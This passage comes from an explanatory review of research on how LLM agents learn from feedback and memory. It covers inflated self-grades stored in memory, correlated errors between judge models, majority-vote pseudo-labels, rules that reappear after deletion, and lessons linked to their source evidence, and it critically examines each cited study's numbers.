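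Later experiments don't settle whether language models respond more strongly to good results than to bad ones. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that language models reacted strongly to the most recent results, whereas people responded in more complex ways. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 almost always began with the same option, and early wins made them stay with it. That fits a stronger response to good results, but the study can't confirm it because it fitted only one learning rate, rather than separate rates for good and bad results.

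If Claude 1.3 really did learn more from good luck, the contrast with Nakayashiki's result suggests that the form of the record matters. A model can overlook a loss in a list of payouts, whereas an instruction to explain a failure draws attention to it. However, the models and tasks were very different, and nobody seems to have tested both forms on the same outcomes.

### Lessons compared with raw records

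A lesson of a few sentences takes up far less of the prompt than a raw log of thousands of moves, like the one in Taxi, and gives the model less to copy. In *Feedback That Backfires*, small models repeated failed software calls less often when an abstract description replaced those calls, and *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that written reflection cut near-identical programs by about a third. But reflection did no better than starting over without seeing the old program, and the smallest model did 6.1 points worse with reflection.

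When the verdicts are accurate, a written lesson can help an agent more than the record alone. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues found that an agent scored 8 percentage points higher when it also wrote a reflection on its latest attempt than when it only saw that attempt.

A model's wrong explanation can persist despite evidence against it. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old Reflexion runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo in ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks where the agent wrote any lessons, at least half of the later lessons were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 lessons from these tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but it wrote 14 lessons about a tomato and a microwave, even though each new attempt began with the correct task description.

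It is less clear how much harm these lessons did. When Dixit and colleagues deleted them and ran the 16 tasks again, the agent solved two on its first try. Those two had taken it seven and eight attempts before. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, although the paper's own list shows that the original agent had solved ten of them within that limit with the wrong lessons in its prompt. Dixit and colleagues take the 14 failures as a sign that the tasks were too hard, but the ten earlier successes mean that either the lessons helped or the new runs were not comparable with the old ones.

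Part of the problem was that the agent was told only that it had failed and had to infer why. Dixit and colleagues therefore used a program to show the model which of its actions had had no effect before it wrote its lesson. The share of lessons naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. The newer GPT-4o mini named the right object every time without this help and solved two.

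A raw record is also easier to correct than a lesson. If someone discovers that a checker was faulty, a program can reverse the checker's old verdicts and recompute every average. A lesson based on those verdicts stays the same unless the program recorded where it came from, and tracing its source gets harder once an agent collects lessons from many tasks. Storing the counts with the lesson would make such corrections possible, but it may not prevent bad choices in the meantime. Nakayashiki's models had the complete log, and six of the eleven still chose the worse tool in at least a tenth of cases.

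## Wrong scores kept in an agent's long-term memory

An agent with a long-term memory keeps its attempts, or lessons from them, and rereads them when a similar task comes up. A wrong score can then mislead it on tasks unrelated to the original mistake. Often nobody checks whether an attempt succeeded, so the model grades its own work with the same misunderstandings it had while doing it. In the main study, models marked between 31% and 76% of their own wrong answers as correct. The agent still did slightly better with self-graded memories than with none, and better still when a program corrected some of the grades.

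### From an attempt to a memory

The details vary between systems, but the loop usually works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as writing a database query to answer a user's question.
2. A grader scores the attempt.
3. A program stores the question, the attempt and the score.
4. When a new task arrives, the program searches the memory and puts a few entries into the prompt. It may pick the most similar entries, the highest-scoring ones, or some mixture.
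5. The agent reads these entries, imitates or avoids what they describe, and makes a new attempt, which goes through the same steps.

The score can affect both which entries the agent sees and how far it trusts them. Some systems store a written lesson instead of the attempt, and some keep only the successful attempts, as the best procedures in text classification did.

In research, the grader usually has the right answer or a set of tests, but deployed agents often have neither, so the same model or a similar one usually does the grading. A model that misreads a question will probably misread it again when it grades the answer. Unlike randomly flipped scores, its grading errors therefore fall on the attempts that it got wrong with confidence.

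### How many wrong answers pass

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4-mini and 41% for the larger GPT-5.4. The procedure for determining the correct answers differed between models, so these percentages aren't a ranking, but the more capable OpenAI model clearly had the problem too.

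A modest rate of false passes can fill a memory with mistakes if the questions are hard. In a pooled set of 300 of Haiku's answers, the model had marked 144 as correct, and only 15 of those really were. (These counts imply that Haiku passed at least 45% of its wrong answers, so they can't describe the same sample as the 31%.)

The grader was even more lenient in a second experiment on BIRD, a test where an agent writes queries for real databases. It passed 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones. By Gupta and Joshi's formula, the informative part of such a verdict is 1 − 0.76 − 0.10, or 0.14, the same as if 43% of verdicts were flipped at random. About 46% of the queries in memory were wrong. Out of every 100, the grader would therefore pass about 35 wrong ones and 49 right ones. This means about 42% of the queries marked as correct were wrong, only slightly below the 46% for all queries,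 so the grade gave the agent almost no information.

### Why the highest scores are the most inflated

Asadolahi and colleagues call the resulting problem the Echo Gap. It exists when an agent's wrong memories have stored scores that are, on average, higher than their true worth, and the agent tends to reuse these memories more often the more overvalued they are.

Suppose an agent's memory holds 100 answers, 40 right (worth 1) and 60 wrong (worth 0). The model scores each answer 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1.

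| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average true worth | Overvalued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 15 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 30 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Whole memory | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.12 too high. If the agent uses only the answers that scored 0.9, their scores are 0.27 too high on average, because choosing the highest scores selects both good answers and answers that were graded too generously. The 15 wrong answers it selects are each overvalued by 0.9, compared with 0.4 for the average wrong answer.

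Choosing by score still helps in this example, since 38% of the chosen answers are wrong, compared with 60% of the whole memory. It stops helping when the scores are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Asadolahi and colleagues ranked 50 of Haiku's answers by score and found no right answers among the top ten. This is weak evidence against the scores, because the whole set seems to have contained only four right answers, and ten drawn at random would miss all four about 40% of the time.

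In a bandit game, an arm that leads by luck tends to lose its lead when the agent plays it again. But an agent that copies a wrong answer from memory will probably produce a similar wrong answer, which the same model will then grade with the same misunderstanding. The memory then holds two similar wrong answers, both graded as correct.

Asadolahi and colleagues also calculate how much inflation can increase the use of wrong memories. They assume that the probability of retrieving a memory with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. For the same 40 right and 60 wrong answers, with T = 0.5, 17% of retrievals would return a wrong answer if the scores were accurate (1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones). If every wrong answer had a score of 0.9 instead, 55% would.

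The paper reports that, among Haiku's wrong memories, the more overvalued ones were reused more often when the program ranked them by score. This follows almost automatically from the ranking rule, because a wrong memory's true worth is zero, so its overvaluation equals its score, and the program prefers high scores. The empirical finding is how many wrong answers received high scores.

### What the inflated scores did to a working agent

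The BIRD agent answered 1,534 questions using a memory design based on Memento, a published system. For each question, the program retrieved the four most similar past cases and showed the agent the grades it had given itself on them. The grades did not affect which cases were retrieved, so any harm had to come from the agent trusting wrong grades.

Asadolahi and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no memory and one whose memory had passed through a correction program they call LUCID. LUCID changes a stored grade from correct to incorrect if the query crashed, timed out, gave different results when run twice, returned nothing although the question expected an answer, or searched for a name that didn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from another case.

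| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with corrections | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory added 1.6 points, and the corrected version added 4.5. The inflated grades therefore removed much of the benefit of memory, but they didn't make the agent worse than one without memory. In each run, the 95% interval for the benefit of the corrections excluded zero, though only narrowly in the first (0.2 to 3.6 points). Some of that benefit may come from the added information that a query had crashed, rather than from removing bias.

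The paper makes a stronger claim, that errors compound as the agent learns from its own mistakes. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the cases it retrieved had been wrongly marked as correct, and on 61% when all of them had. A simple model of the feedback loop, based on this relationship, predicts that 45% of the trusted cases in memory will be wrong, close to the 42% observed. Without feedback, the model predicts 28%.

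This evidence is weaker than it looks. The prediction of 28% is based on the assumption that an agent unaffected by bad memories would fail on 32% of questions, but the agent with no memory failed on 47.6%. If the same grader had judged that agent's queries, about 43% of the queries the grader passed would have been wrong, even without feedback. The more likely explanation is that similar questions tend to be hard for the same reasons. An agent that fails on a question has probably failed on similar ones too, and would have failed on this one even without reading about those. Asadolahi and colleagues did find the relationship at each of three levels of difficulty, but those levels are broad. The relationship was also slightly steeper when they counted the eight most similar cases, although the agent had read only four of them.

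### Why another judge may not help

The obvious remedy is to have a second model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues tried several such checkers on Haiku's factual answers. They lowered the scores of answers that each checker doubted, then measured the correlation between the corrected scores and the truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

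| Checker | Its verdicts and the truth | Its errors and Haiku's | Corrected scores and the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
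| Search for outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Judges from another company made many of the same errors as Haiku, presumably because language models learn similar things from similar text and so accept the same wrong answers. Combining the judges didn't help either. The errors of the two strongest had a correlation of 0.69. If the errors of all three were that closely correlated, together they would give only about as much information as 1.3 independent judges. When all three agreed, they were right 21% of the time.

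Asadolahi and colleagues explain this with some simple algebra. Suppose a program moves each score a fraction α of the way towards the checker's verdict, and the checker repeats a share β of the original error. Apart from the checker's own separate mistakes, the share of the error that remains is

1 − α(1 − β).

If β is 1, this equals 1 for every α, so the correction removes no error however strongly the program applies it. If β is 0.5, even accepting the checker's verdict completely leaves half of the error. A useful checker's verdicts must therefore track whether answers are correct, and its mistakes must differ from the original grader's. The paper calls this the Error-Independence Assumption. This requirement also explains why lowering every score by the same amount fails, since that can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score.

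Searching for outside evidence worked far better than using any judge. With this method, the program lowered 123 scores, none of them for the 15 right answers. But each check requires a search, and the method suits questions whose answers are already written down somewhere. An agent that can find facts this reliably would do better to search before answering.

The BIRD checks are a more realistic kind of outside verification. They need no extra calls to a language model, and 90% of the queries they flagged were wrong. But they miss most wrong queries, because a query can run without errors and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. Lowering the scores of flagged memories helps as long as enough of those memories are wrong. The break-even point is 50% if lowering a good memory's score does as much harm as lowering a bad memory's score does good.

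### When the majority is wrong

A model can also grade itself by voting, as in *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which treats the model's most common answer as correct. Given a test question, a program finds similar questions that come without answers. The model answers each of these eight times, and the program tells it that the answers matching the most common one are correct and the others are wrong. The model then writes comments on its reasoning. With all this in its prompt, it answers the original question eight times, and the program takes another vote.

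The method often worked. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 34.8% to 55.3% on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and from 7.9% to 18.8% on the harder AIME 2024. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.2% to 18.0% on a difficult medical test. The final vote may account for part of these gains. The method also takes a lot of compute, since ten steps require 168 model calls for a single question.

Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If there are two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote among eight independent tries (with ties broken at random) is right about 71% of the time. That falls to 29% if the model is right 40% of the time. With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, but it has to be more common than any single wrong one.

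Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, and the model answers 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. The program marks the 12s as correct and the other answers, including the three 15s, as wrong, so seven of its eight verdicts are false. The verdicts are also consistent with each other, and nothing in the prompt would indicate to the model that they are wrong.

More votes can make a wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies voting as a reward for training, distinguishes errors caused by a small sample from errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. A larger sample reduces the first kind of error but makes the second kind more certain.

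Performance in Jiang and colleagues' experiments also declined in the later steps. On the AMC problems, Qwen3-8B fell below its starting accuracy at steps 6 and 10. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to long prompts full of contradictory material. Wrong majorities could contribute, since a prompt with more questions is more likely to contain at least one set of false verdicts.

### Errors that return after someone deletes them

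An agent's memory can contain mistakes even when every score is correct, because a score shows only whether an attempt succeeded, and the model has to infer why. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken inference might survive after a program removes it.

Suppose a shopping agent writes the rule "Always choose the first search result" and follows it for ten tasks. The program then identifies the rule as bad and deletes it, but keeps the records of the ten tasks, which show the agent choosing the first result every time, sometimes successfully. When the model next looks for patterns in its records, it may write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

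The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records and outcomes but never stores the rules. For each new task, the agent either reads similar records directly or has a model write guidance from them, which is discarded after the task. The guidance can describe useful actions, suggest an overall plan, or warn against past mistakes. An ordinary program chooses among these options based on their past success on similar tasks, much as the UCB bandit algorithm chooses between arms.

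Wang and colleagues tested this with three open models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, with true outcomes, and then attempted new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only records, 49.0% for one that stored only rules and summaries, and 49.3% for one that stored both.

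A more direct test kept the method the same and changed only whether the program discarded the guidance or stored it for later tasks:

| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance did harm in all four cases, most of all to the weaker model. This doesn't establish that errors led to more errors, because old guidance may have been a poor fit for new tasks or may have taken up prompt space that would have been better used for records.

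The evidence that bad rules lead to more bad rules is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as bad if the agent did at least five points worse on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the settings they examined, rules written from records that earlier bad rules had influenced were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 points. But a sound rule for hard tasks would also be flagged, and so would later rules for the same tasks. The paper presents the result as an association, not as proof of a cause.

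Deliberately wrong guidance did little immediate harm in a small test. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no guidance, 40% with useful guidance and 20% with wrong guidance. The difference between wrong guidance and none is about one task.

In these tests, Anti-Persistence, which discards guidance, averaged about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for the agent that stored only records. The reduction came mainly from Llama-4-Scout, and Anti-Persistence used more calls in five of the nine combinations. It does not change the stored records, so an agent can still copy a mistake directly from an old attempt.

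Checking rules before storing them gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule, the rules-only agent's success rate on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues gave the approved rules to the Anti-Persistence agent as a permanent addition, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Approved rules can evidently still be worse than guidance written for the current task.

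### Lessons with a link to the evidence

A program can keep a lesson with a link to the attempt it came from, so that the agent can check it. Lee, Choi and colleagues built such a system, WikiTrace, after examining how memory causes failures (*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, 2026). They collected 355 cases in which an agent with one of five memory systems failed a task that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful attempts to look for the cause of each failure.

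| Cause of the failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong memory item | 70 | 20% |
| It used a sound item on a task the item didn't cover | 41 | 12% |
| It misread or misapplied a sound item | 45 | 13% |
| It followed a sound item and overlooked a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% |

In 52% of cases, following a memory item led the agent to fail, but the item itself was wrong in only 20%. All the systems had learned from true outcomes, so these wrong items came from faulty reasoning about correct verdicts. In one household task, the agent had to look at a vase under a lamp. According to a stored rule, the vase could stand beside the lit lamp, but the attempt behind the rule showed that the agent had to pick the object up. The agent followed the rule, declared the task finished and failed.

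WikiTrace gives the agent all the lessons at the start, each with links to a summary and the complete record of the original attempt. The prompt tells the agent to open these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and whenever an action fails. Lee and colleagues compared this with giving the agent the same lessons without links, using DeepSeek V4 Flash on eight sets of tasks. They measured regression, the rate at which an agent fails tasks it usually solves without memory. With links, regression fell from 6.5% to 4.5% and the average score rose from 87.0 to 90.2. The agent without memory scored 79.5.

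An agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time, so the regression figures need a baseline. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Even the unlinked lessons therefore made such failures less common than they were without memory. Many of the 171 cases with no link to memory were probably due to this ordinary variation.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the evidence. The version without links had no instruction to check lessons, and WikiTrace outperformed it even in runs where the agent opened no records. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instructions may have made it more selective. Still, the advantage was larger when the agent opened a record, particularly after an action failed.

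The links made each task about 17% more expensive than the lessons alone. They help only if the agent suspects a problem, and it opened an earlier record in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Showing every lesson at the start also becomes impractical as the memory grows. The agent can use a record to spot a faulty explanation, but it can spot a faulty score only if the record shows what really happened. If the agent graded its own database query, it would be checking its old reasoning with the same misunderstanding that produced it.

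In Lee and colleagues' tests on two sets of tasks, lessons from failed attempts alone led to better results than lessons from successful ones alone, and using both was best. In text classification, however, removing the failures helped, though a rejected label gives a model little information. Without links, lessons from failures also had the highest regression rates in Lee and colleagues' comparison, at 9.3% and 9.4%. Links lowered these to 7.1% and 8.9%.

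Training may make agents less dependent on a clean memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to do tasks with full records of past attempts in their prompts. The trained agents often kept their gains when the records were imperfect, and some benefited from records of their own failed attempts. This training requires access to the model's weights and examples of successful attempts, which scripted experts provided in these experiments. An agent that has to grade its own work usually doesn't have such examples.
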